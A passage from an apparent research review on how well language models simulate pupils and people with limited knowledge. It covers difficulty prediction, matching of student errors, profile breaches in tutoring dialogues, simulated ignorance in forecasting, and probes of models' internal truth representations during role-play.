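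In the Norwegian data, the six models scored near the ceiling, and their correlations with real difficulty were only 0.24 to 0.33, compared with 0.90 for the other group of real pupils. Random guessing reached 0.41 because its success depends on the question format. A guesser has a 50% chance on a true-or-false statement but a much smaller one on a checkbox question, where every box has to be right. Real pupils also found the checkbox questions much harder, so the format is apparently a better guide to difficulty than the models' few mistakes.

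Good results on US mathematics tests don't guarantee good results on other tests. Acquaye and colleagues tried their method on 150 British middle-school mathematics questions and got a correlation of 0.31. This was slightly better than two methods trained on real pupils' results, but less than half the same model's correlation on the US questions. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* describes a related approach by Park and colleagues, who used different models as students of different ability instead of giving one model several personas. On questions from a database course, the correlation with real difficulty was 0.35.

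Test designers also need to know a question's discrimination, which is how well it separates strong students from weak ones. Estimating it accurately requires simulated students of different abilities to succeed and fail on the right questions, so an accurate class average is not enough. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out that discrimination is harder to infer from a question's text than difficulty is.

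### Whether weaker models make better pupils

Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker mathematics tend to simulate pupils better. If that is right, competence gets in the way of simulation, as the competence paradox predicts. The table shows how many of the questions each model solved when simply asked to solve them, and how well its simulated classes predicted difficulty, measured as a correlation averaged over the three grades.

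| Family | Model | Questions solved | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma-3-4B | 56% | 0.61 |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 0.68 |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-27B | 74% | 0.72 |
| Gemma | Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 0.71 |
| Gemma | Gemma-3-27B | 83% | 0.72 |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 0.43 |
| Llama | Llama-3.3-70B | 92% | 0.52 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 0.59 |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 0.58 |
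| Qwen | Qwen3-4B | 93% | 0.60 |

The five Gemma models were generally weaker at mathematics than the other models, and all five predicted difficulty better. Within the Gemma family, however, the weakest model made the worst predictions and the strongest did as well as any. The larger Llama model also predicted difficulty better than the smaller one. The three Qwen models were too similar in ability to show a trend.

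Weaker models therefore have an advantage across families, but within a family the advantage disappears or reverses. Something else about the Gemma models may be responsible, such as how readily they follow a description of a pupil. To separate this from mathematical ability, researchers would need to test several models from each family that cover the same range of ability.

A model's competence may still make it harder to simulate less able people. A model that solves nearly everything makes few mistakes from which to infer difficulty, unless the persona leads it to make more. In Li and colleagues' medical exam, over 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for people. Difficulty estimated from which models got each question right had a correlation of only 0.13 with human difficulty. For SAT mathematics, where fewer of the hard questions were trivial for models,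 the correlation was 0.39.

The Norwegian results fit this explanation only loosely. The two models with the lowest scores, Mixtral-8x22B and GPT-4o-mini, had the highest correlations with real difficulty. But this is weak evidence, because all six models were very accurate and the differences between them were small. A very weak model would have the opposite problem, because it would fail questions that most children can answer. The most useful model for sorting questions may be one that struggles with some of them for the same reasons children do. Its answers would then reflect its own limits as well as the persona's.

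### Why early experiments found larger drops

In Milička and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their answers considerably when they played young children, and Benedetto and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to simulate students at distinct levels. The four studies only partly support the conclusion that older models could lower their abilities and newer ones can't.

A model's age can't fully explain how far its score falls. Under Srivatsa and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3.5's score fell much further than o3-mini's, which longer post-training on correct solutions could explain. But the score of Qwen2.5-7B, which is newer than GPT-3.5, fell further still, while Llama-3.1-70B's barely moved. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's score stayed almost the same. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in these studies, lowered its score a good deal once it had a target.

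The form of the prompt is a better-supported explanation, because Srivatsa and colleagues compared several prompts on the same models and questions. Their two longer prompts drew on ones that Benedetto and colleagues had developed for GPT-3.5. Milička and colleagues' expert prompt likewise made the model explain what children of a given age understand before it answered as a child of that age. Early successes may thus have depended on prompts that helped the model work out which mistakes to make, help that a bare instruction to be a weak student doesn't give.

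The task may matter as much, although none of the four studies can confirm it. Textbooks describe how three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks, but not how many ten-year-olds misread a particular Norwegian text about New Year's traditions. For the Norwegian text, the model has to estimate for itself whether a child would fail, and it may underestimate the difficulty because it can find the answer.

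Early results may also look better because Milička and colleagues had no real children's scores on the same tasks for comparison. Such scores can show that a drop was too small or too large. In eighth-grade mathematics, the persona lowered GPT-3.5 from the 71st to the 12th percentile, which left it further from the average real pupil than before. A study that tested only whether the persona lowered the score would have counted this as a success.

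A proper test would compare old and new models playing the same personas on both a false-belief story and a school test, using short and detailed prompts. The older models could be openly available ones such as Llama 2.

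## Whether the mistakes are human ones and last through a conversation

A simulated class can match a real class's average score by making random mistakes, but a trainee teacher who practised on it would learn to correct mistakes that children don't make. Researchers therefore compare the simulated mistakes with those real people make on the same questions. They also check whether a simulated pupil's mistake persists once a teacher starts asking about it.

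### Which wrong answers models give

Multiple-choice tests suit this comparison because test writers design wrong options to attract people with particular misunderstandings. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 openly available models on 1,053 questions in reading, US history and economics. For each question, they knew what share of test-takers had chosen each of the four options. They told each model to select the correct answer, without assigning it a persona, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. The study therefore shows whether a model's own uncertainty resembles the spread of people's answers, but it gives only indirect evidence of what a persona prompt might achieve.

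Large models put almost all the probability on one option. To give them a fair chance, Säuberli and colleagues spread each model's probabilities out until they matched the human shares as closely as possible. They then compared the models with a simple rule that gives the correct option the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the three wrong ones. They measured the distance from the human answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

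KL = Σ P ln(P/Q)

P and Q are the two distributions, and the sum runs over the four options. Suppose 60% of pupils choose the right answer, 30% choose one tempting wrong answer, and 5% choose each of the others. A rule that gives 60% to the right answer and splits the rest evenly has a divergence of about 0.15. A model that also gives 60% to the right answer, but puts 30% on a wrong option that only 5% of pupils chose, has a divergence of about 0.45. To get a lower divergence than the rule, a model has to predict, at least roughly, which wrong option tempts pupils.

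Only a few very large models beat the baseline significantly, and only on the easiest of the four levels of a Cambridge reading test for learners of English. Smaller models did no better. Base models gave similar results and were slightly less human-like, so post-training doesn't seem to be the cause here. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

Adding personas seems to help little. In the simulated classes of Acquaye and colleagues, the most popular wrong option matched that of real pupils on about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Picking at random among the wrong options would match 25–33% of the time, so the weakest models did about as well as chance. Acquaye and colleagues give a lower figure for chance, 20–25%, because they count the right answer as a possible pick. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) cites a finding that models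 asked to write wrong options often fail to anticipate common student errors.

Conversations are a harder test, because a model has to produce the mistake itself. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used about 1,900 online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school pupils with a mathematics question. They gave a model the chat so far, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared this with the real one. For turns where the pupil made an error, the table shows how often the model made the same one.

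| How the researchers set up the simulated pupil | Same error as the real pupil |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to behave like a student | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, with the pupil's personality traits | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, with a similar conversation as an example | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning before it replied | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on real pupils' messages | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the pupil's behaviour in the whole chat | 18.7% |

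In the last row, the model already had a summary of how the pupil would behave, and it still missed the error four times out of five. These percentages need some allowance for chance, since nobody could predict every error from a few lines of chat. Scarlatos and colleagues say the highest achievable score is unknown.

Prompted models often failed to imitate pupils because they answered correctly. Jiang and colleagues used the same collection of chats and a second one, in which the tutor was a language model. On turns where the real pupil made an error, prompted models wrote an error-free reply 82% to 93% of the time. One pupil, for example, multiplied out 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4. All four prompted simulations of that pupil gave the correct answer, 3n − 12.

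### Pupils who know more than their profile allows

To be useful to a trainee teacher, a simulated pupil has to behave like the same pupil throughout a conversation, though it doesn't have to copy a particular child. *StudentSim* (2026) cites a study in which instructors found simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

Xu and colleagues examined such inconsistencies in 130 conversations between teachers and three simulated pupils, each with a written profile. One was Raphael, who doesn't understand borrowing. Cecilia, a first-grader, adds by drawing circles and counting on from the first number, and doesn't know that 6 + 2 equals 2 + 6. Caleb, a fifth-grader, has correctly identified a mystery powder as baking soda, but he thinks all five of his tests were equally important and doesn't realise that fewer would have been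 enough. GPT-4o played Cecilia, and GPT-5.3-chat played the two boys.

Human annotators had marked the replies that broke a profile. Xu and colleagues sorted these breaches with the help of four language models and settled the cases by hand when fewer than three models agreed. They distinguished two kinds of competence leakage. In knowledge leakage, the pupil uses knowledge or a method that the profile rules out. In metacognition leakage, the pupil notices a mistake or learns something that it should not. Raphael, for instance, told a teacher that he had gone wrong "by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time".

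A pupil can also know too little. When a teacher asked Raphael to take 70 from 120, he said he didn't know. By his usual method, he should have confidently answered 150.

| | Cecilia (adding) | Raphael (subtracting) | Caleb (mystery powder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies by the simulated pupil | 958 | 1,768 | 613 |
| Breaches of the profile | 181 | 251 | 56 |
| Share that were knowledge leakage | 36.5% | 66.9% | 55.4% |
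| Share that were metacognition leakage | 7.7% | 12.4% | 10.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that most breaches showed too much competence. This clearly holds for Raphael and Caleb. For Cecilia, the two kinds of leakage make up only 44.2% of breaches, so most were of some other kind.

The overall rate in the table, 488 breaches in 3,339 replies, is higher than it would be in a random sample, because Xu and colleagues included only conversations in which annotators had found at least one breach of the simulated pupil's profile. The mix of breaches also depends on what the teachers asked.

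A simulated pupil can also break its profile and still behave like a real child. Under his profile, Raphael must not learn borrowing however well a teacher explains it, because the exercise is meant to train teachers to draw out a pupil's thinking, but a real eight-year-old might learn it. Still, a detailed profile settles questions that a phrase like "a struggling eight-year-old" leaves open. According to the profile, for example, Raphael can't check a subtraction by adding, so a simulated Raphael who finds his mistake that way has clearly broken the profile.

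### The same question with and without a conversation

Xu and colleagues then took questions on which Raphael or Caleb had shown too much competence and asked models the same questions again under four conditions. The model had the pupil's profile in all four.

- **Single question:** The model received only the teacher's question, reworded where necessary so that it made sense on its own.
- **History as background:** The model's instructions also contained a transcript of the original conversation up to that question.
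- **History as conversation:** The model received the same exchanges as a conversation in progress, with the pupil's original replies presented as its own.
- **New conversation:** The model played the pupil from the beginning and wrote all the replies itself. GPT-5 adjusted the teacher's lines where they no longer fitted.

Each model answered each question three times per condition. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had made the original mistakes, broke the profile again.

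| Condition | Raphael | Caleb |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| History as background | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| History as conversation | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| New conversation | 70.0% | 33.3% |

These rates cover only questions on which the model had already failed once, so they do not show how often it fails on ordinary questions. A figure of 61.7% means that the model failed again on such a question about six times in ten. Comparing the conditions is more informative. Asking a single question gave the lowest failure rate in four of the five model set-ups that Xu and colleagues tested, so a developer who checks a simulated pupil only with isolated questions will probably overestimate how well it keeps to its profile.

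Xu and colleagues suggest that, in a conversation, keeping the misconception competes with responding to the teacher. Earlier breaches of Raphael's profile may also cause later ones. The subtraction conversations contained more than five breaches each on average, so a model often continues a conversation in which Raphael has already shown that he knows too much. Simulator theory predicts that the model will keep him consistent with the text so far. This would help explain why GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile less often when it wrote the whole conversation itself, although its own earlier replies could contain slips too.

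The judgments are also somewhat uncertain. Four language models decided whether each new reply broke the profile. They were shown the original faulty reply and told why it was wrong, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. The researchers checked about 200 replies on which at least three of these judges had agreed, and reached the same verdict in 81% of cases. Differences of a few points between conditions therefore mean little, but the rise from 62% to 90% is harder to explain by judging errors.

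### Whether the correction has to fit the mistake

Feedback about a different mistake should rarely correct a student's misconception. For example, a pupil who works out 182 − 125 by Raphael's method gets 63 instead of 57. An explanation of borrowing might change the pupil's mind, but a remark about some other mistake should not. Do and colleagues tested this on seven openly available models. They told each model that it was a student who believed a certain wrong answer, and then gave it one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, and misaligned feedback addressed a different one. With generic feedback, the student was told only that the answer was wrong and asked to try again.

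They called a change to the correct answer a flip and combined the flip rates into one number:

Selective Flip Score = F(targeted) − ½ × [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

A pupil who flipped only after targeted feedback would score 1, and one who flipped equally often after all three kinds of feedback would score 0. The table shows five of the seven models on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
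|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

One reply shows that the right answers came from the model's own knowledge rather than the teacher's feedback. The simulated pupil had given 13 as the solution to |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The teacher's misaligned feedback said only that the bars apply to the whole expression. The pupil answered that it had forgotten that absolute values are never negative, which the teacher had not mentioned. Replies with a sensible explanation like this were much more common than bare agreement with the teacher.

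Do and colleagues also had the models explain their wrong answers before giving them feedback. Several of the stronger models described the misconception well but dropped it at the first correction. A convincing explanation of a mistake is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep making it.

The prompt never named the misconception that a correction had to fit, which made the experiment harder for the models. Do and colleagues also had no data on how children respond to the same feedback. Some children would correct the answer 63 after a plain "try again", because wrong answers are sometimes slips. A rate above 90% looks too high, but nobody has measured the rate among children.

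Do and colleagues trained two of the smaller models to be more selective, using example replies in which the pupil gave way only to targeted feedback. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on the arithmetic problems by 0.56, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of real multiple-choice questions by only 0.09. GPT-4o-mini had written the example replies, so the models learned the researchers' idea of a stubborn pupil rather than how real pupils behave.

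### When a mistake spreads too far

Training can also make a mistake too general. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three small models on equations whose worked solutions all contained the same misconception. One such misconception is multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5. The researchers wanted a model to make the mistake on at least 90% of the problems where it applied and to solve at least 90% of the others correctly.

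When trained only on faulty examples, the models learned the misconception but became much worse at equations where it didn't apply. A pupil who can't multiply out brackets should still be able to solve x + 3 = 8. Adding correct solutions to the training data largely restored the models' accuracy on such equations, and one correct solution for every four faulty ones could be enough. When Liu and colleagues trained the models on ten misconceptions at once, this loss of accuracy disappeared even without the added correct solutions, and accuracy at solving equations correctly rose from 93% to 98%. The researchers suggest that seeing many different errors helps a model separate right methods from wrong ones.

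The worked steps were essential. Models trained on final wrong answers alone reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. This supports the objection to Do and colleagues' prompts, since a wrong answer without the steps seems to give a model too little information about the mistake behind it.

Some misconceptions are also easier for models to learn than others. An earlier study, *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024), reports that a model reproduced one misconception about 95% of the time after training on 100 examples but had trouble learning others. Both studies used artificial problems and textbook misconceptions, so they show that a model can learn to follow a faulty rule, but not that it makes the same mixture of errors as a real pupil.

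### Whether stronger models do better

Xu and colleagues tested their four conditions on GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.3-chat and two settings of GPT-5.5, and found that more capable models generally broke the profiles less often. Studies of pupils' scores by Balog and Bakken and by Acquaye and colleagues suggest the opposite trend. Do and colleagues likewise report that stronger models are less selective about corrections.

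This last result follows partly from how the score is calculated. Do and colleagues measured capability by the flip rate after generic feedback, and the Selective Flip Score subtracts half of that rate. A model that corrects itself more often after "try again" therefore counts as more capable and, other things being equal, gets a lower score. The score does not fall steadily with model size. The two Llama models in the table have almost the same score although one is about nine times larger, and the small Qwen3-4B scores as low as the largest models. Scores differ mainly between model families, as they did for Acquaye and colleagues.

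Xu and colleagues chose their questions because GPT-5.3-chat had failed on them, which biases the comparison against that model and towards models with different weaknesses. This doesn't obviously favour GPT-5.5 over GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini. But all the models came from one company, and GPT-5.5 was also one of the four judges.

The prompts may explain the rest of the disagreement. Raphael's profile sets out his faulty method column by column and even supplies sentences for him to say, so a model can keep to it largely by following instructions, which newer models may do better. Balog and Bakken and *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* named only a type of pupil in their prompts. The model then has to work out for itself what the pupil would get wrong, and a model that can answer every question easily has little basis for doing this.

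Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students*. They gave Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o lists of the mathematical skills a pupil had and lacked, and measured the mismatch between the list and the simulated pupil's results in each skill. A perfect match would be 0, and a model that got half the questions right in every skill would have a mismatch of 0.5. With instructions and examples together, the mismatch was 0.08 for grade 4 and 0.12 for grade 5. With either alone, it was between 0.46 and 0.59, so listing the missing skills was not enough. The models also differed in ways that their mathematical ability doesn't explain. DeepSeek was good at the problems but kept many of the skills it was supposed to lack, while Claude suppressed those skills most thoroughly.

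A model can match such a list without making the mistakes a pupil would. When, according to the list, a fourth-grader didn't know fractions, Claude got none of the fraction questions right. A real pupil guessing among four options would get about a quarter of them right.

Jiang and colleagues found evidence that more description is not enough. They checked how often a simulated pupil's error matched the real pupil's in the kind of knowledge involved, the step where it occurred and its cause. This test is looser than the exact match that Scarlatos and colleagues required.

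| What the prompt contained | Human tutors' chats | AI tutor's chats |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student role | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| The role and written limits on knowledge and reasoning | 15.0% | 6.7% |
| The role and a profile based on the pupil's history | 17.2% | 11.0% |

The limits in the second row describe what a learner can reach and how deeply the learner reasons, whereas Raphael's profile names the exact procedure that produces his errors. That precision may matter more than the amount of description. But the models that Chen and colleagues tested in *MalruleLib* applied even a clearly described misconception correctly less than half the time.

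The difference in prompts is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tested it by giving weak and strong models both kinds of prompt. The studies also measured different things. Xu and colleagues checked whether a model obeyed a description, while the studies of scores checked whether it resembled real children. A stronger model could be better at obeying descriptions but worse at resembling real children.

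More reasoning before the reply has not consistently improved the simulations. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke the profiles slightly less often on single questions but more often in all three conversation conditions. In Do and colleagues' experiment, the version of Qwen3-80B that reasons step by step and the version that doesn't both scored 0.01 on the arithmetic problems. Scarlatos and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini, reasoning before each message, matched real pupils' wording more closely than GPT-4.1 did with its ordinary prompts, but repeated the pupils' errors least often of all. Because these are two different models, reasoning may not be the cause of these differences.

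## Whether a model can set aside what it knows

When a model simulating a pupil answers 325 − 74 with 351, the answer doesn't show whether the model also worked out 251. Comparing the model with a copy that had never learned to subtract would help to find out, but no such copy exists. Knowledge of past events is easier to test. A model's training data end at a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, so they can include the outcomes of earlier elections and wars but not of later ones. Researchers can therefore tell a model to forget an outcome and compare its answers with those of a model whose cutoff came before the event.

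### Forecasting events that have already happened

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before all nine models' knowledge cutoffs, so every model had probably seen them. The answers to the other 276 became known after all the cutoffs, so no model had seen them.

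The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and to give a probability for each event. On the older questions the models had to simulate ignorance, which means answering as if they did not know something in their training data. They did not have to simulate it on the newer questions, because the answers were not in that data. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that follows the instruction completely should do about equally well on both.

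The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

B = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better: a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. On the newer questions the models averaged 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 someone would get by always saying 50%.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the older and newer questions. A difference in difficulty does not seem to explain most of the rest, because early forecasts by Metaculus users scored about the same on both sets, 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. The models' remaining gap was about six to eight times as large as that 0.011 difference.

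Comparing two models gives stronger evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data included the outcomes of events from the last three months of 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended earlier and did not. On the same questions from those months, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose outcomes were in neither model's training data, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it is not the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, which was September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

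The 52% figure is less certain than the existence of the leak. A model that ignored everything it learned about events after January 2023 would have to forecast at most about fifteen months ahead on the older questions and more than two years ahead on the newer ones. Distant events are harder to forecast, so a small gap might remain even if the model forgot perfectly. Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1 avoids this problem because both models answered the same questions.

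The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, which Li and colleagues attribute to the heavy coverage of events such as elections. The remaining gaps were 0.010 in business and 0.111 in geopolitics, which implies gaps of roughly 0.11 and 0.17 before the instruction. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates how much of an outcome a model has memorised from how strongly the memory affects its forecast. The models had apparently memorised a good deal about both fields, so the difference seems to come mostly from how strongly that memory still affected their forecasts after the instruction.

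Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal the leak. The three models trained to reason step by step had a gap of 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other six. When all nine had to write out their reasoning, the gaps were no smaller, at 0.097 and 0.067. Yet an automatic check found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning models' texts and 98.2% of the others'.

Gemini-2.5-Pro, for example, had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It reasoned from past wars that the chance might be 10–20%, then answered 4%. It may have gone lower because it knew there was no ceasefire, but a well-informed person could have given the same number in January 2023. Only the average over many questions shows that the models used knowledge they were supposed to set aside.

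### What an instruction to forget can suppress

Forecast scores show that models use knowledge they are meant to set aside, but not on which kinds of question this happens. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They counted the instruction as successful when it changed the model's answer to fit that date or, for word meanings, moved the answer closer to the older meaning.

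| What the model had to forget | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The fact in question | Who is US president, with a cutoff in 2022 | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | "TikTok", with a cutoff around 2010 | 70.0% |
| An event that changed the answer | The year of the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff in 2018 | 19.2% |

The Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Someone in 2018 would have said 2020, the scheduled year. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to notice for itself that its answer depends on something it should not know.

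Reasoning models did much better on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%, depending on the wording of the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o stayed between 12% and 20%. But in the forecasting study reasoning models had the larger gaps, probably because the tasks differ. A model that knows why the Games moved can work out that people in 2018 expected them in 2020, so it can get the right answer by using the knowledge it is supposed to lack. A forecasting question has no earlier answer to reconstruct, and even a small shift in the forecast towards the real outcome improves the score.

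In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the model restate its cutoff date in one sentence, then recall facts relevant to the question, with their years, before answering. This worked better than the plain instruction. The table shows how often models gave the answer that was correct at the cutoff date on questions like the one about the Olympics.

| Model | Plain instruction | With "think step by step" | With both recall steps |
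|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asai and colleagues suspect that free reasoning brings up later events, which then lead the model to return to its usual answer. The recall steps helped less with direct facts and word meanings, and with them gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse on direct facts. The gains within this study are more reliable than the absolute levels. Given the same plain instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of such questions in Gao and colleagues' experiment and on 57% in this study, where the researchers had filtered the questions differently.

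Asai and colleagues also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 named historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The recall steps raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer was "no" at every cutoff, so a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%. The test shows that a model can deny an event on request, which is easier than reasoning as though the event had not happened.

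### Not saying and not using

A character can keep quiet about a fact and still act on it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests both what characters say and what they do in scenes from games. In one scene, a character who doesn't speak Spanish overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. The prompt contains the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said.

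Each of the 480 scenes was paired with another that differed only in the hidden object and place. Zhang counted how often a reply revealed its own scene's hidden details and subtracted how often it named the other scene's, to correct for lucky guesses. The difference averaged 67 percentage points across eleven openly available models when the character could not understand the speech, and 72 points when the character could not hear it. Misreading the prompt explains little of this, because ten of the eleven models correctly stated in at least 87% of scenes that the character could not understand the speech. One reply contradicted itself: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

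Zhang also tested whether the secret affected what characters did, by having four of the models choose in character between two places to search. The character chose the first place 49 to 63 percentage points more often when the object was hidden there than when it was hidden in the second. Checking only what the character says would miss this effect.

Current commercial models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested revealed the secret at a rate of 9 points or less, and the sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, improved from 26 points to 3 on one version of the task when it reasoned longer. The results sometimes depended on details of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the layout of the scene, the description of the character and the wording of the instructions and question. Zhang asked the commercial models only what the character had heard, so the experiment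 shows that most of them can avoid saying a secret but doesn't test whether they avoid using it.

The same gap appears with knowledge from training. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated Shakespeare who says he doesn't know Beth Harmon, a fictional chess player, and then answers a question about who taught her the game.

### Whether the right answer stays readable inside the model

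A model's internal activity may contain a correct answer even when its output shows no sign of one. Models process text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as the truth of a statement from these numbers.

Early work suggested that models often compute the right answer before giving a wrong one. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples of a sorting task, all with wrong labels, and then a new case. This resembles setting up a persona by example. They read off the answer the model would have given at each layer. In GPT-J, an openly available model, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples up to about the thirteenth layer, after which the model with wrong examples increasingly copied the errors. The wrong examples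 lowered its accuracy from 65.5% to 37.4%. Switching off the layers after the sixteenth raised it to 47.7%, recovering a little over a third of the loss. In two other models the gain was less than three percentage points, so the right answer was at most partly available in the earlier layers.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They trained probes only on Alice's answers and applied them to Bob's. They scored the probes on a scale from 0% (follows Bob's errors) to 100% (follows the truth). The best method averaged 89%. When they trained the probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, it scored 75%, with 81% for addition, 88% for multiplication and only 49% for subtraction.

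However, Bob's arithmetic differs from a child's. In the addition task, he accepts a result if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. A model would struggle to apply this rule without working out the true sum, so a probe unsurprisingly finds it. Raphael, the simulated pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, never needs the true result.

Arithmetic also makes probe results hard to interpret. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could identify the correct result more than 90% of the time, even when the model gave a wrong one. But the model's activity also contains the two numbers in the problem, so a probe could learn to do the sum itself. The paper suggests that the probe more likely refines partial information about the result. In either case, finding 251 with a probe when the simulated pupil writes 351 would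 not by itself prove that the model had calculated 251.

Sometimes a model's output probabilities reflect knowledge that its answers don't. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a very small model on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time and was right half the time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions very well, but so did the model's preference for "yes" over "no", which was stronger for the valid ones. That preference was too strong overall, and correcting for it with a single number raised accuracy to 81%. In a maze task that the model couldn't solve, the probe found almost nothing. A wrong answer can thus come from missing knowledge or from knowledge that doesn't change the final choice, and comparing the probe with the model's output probabilities helps to tell these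 apart.

These models were making ordinary mistakes or had learned to make errors. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) comes closest to studying a simulated person with limited knowledge. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play fifteen people from the past, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and probed how the models represented statements such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which Darwin would have believed.

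Prompting made Llama take on the character's identity every time, but its internal measure of truth, as read by a probe, changed much less. False statements the character would have believed fell less on this measure than other false statements, but they stayed on the false side. More importantly for simulated ignorance, modern truths the character would have rejected did not fall significantly more than truths the character would have accepted. The evidence for this last finding is weaker because the researchers could not match the two groups by topic.

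The characters also gave up their beliefs easily. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama further on 300 in-character replies, presented one of the character's false beliefs as Llama's own statement, and asked whether it was sure. Llama stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the character's era. It often backed down while still speaking as the character. More intensive character training raised the figure for false beliefs to 62% and somewhat shifted Llama's internal measure of truth, so training can instill a persona more deeply than a prompt usually does.

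*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found larger changes without additional training. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. A probe that had separated true from false answers to basic science questions then classified true answers as false and false ones as true. They trained a second probe that worked on opposite day, but it also flipped in longer role-play conversations, such as one in which the model played a conscious machine. Answers related to the conversation flipped, while those about general facts mostly did not. The effect was weaker in a smaller version of the model and almost absent in the smallest. It was also much weaker after a clearly fictional story.

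Murray Shanahan, one of the researchers, also helped develop simulator theory, and the results fit the theory well. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung depending on which side was speaking. A role can evidently change more than the final choice of words. But a reversed reading doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. If a probe reliably classifies true answers as false, the model still distinguishes true from false, and anyone who knows about the reversal can recover the truth.

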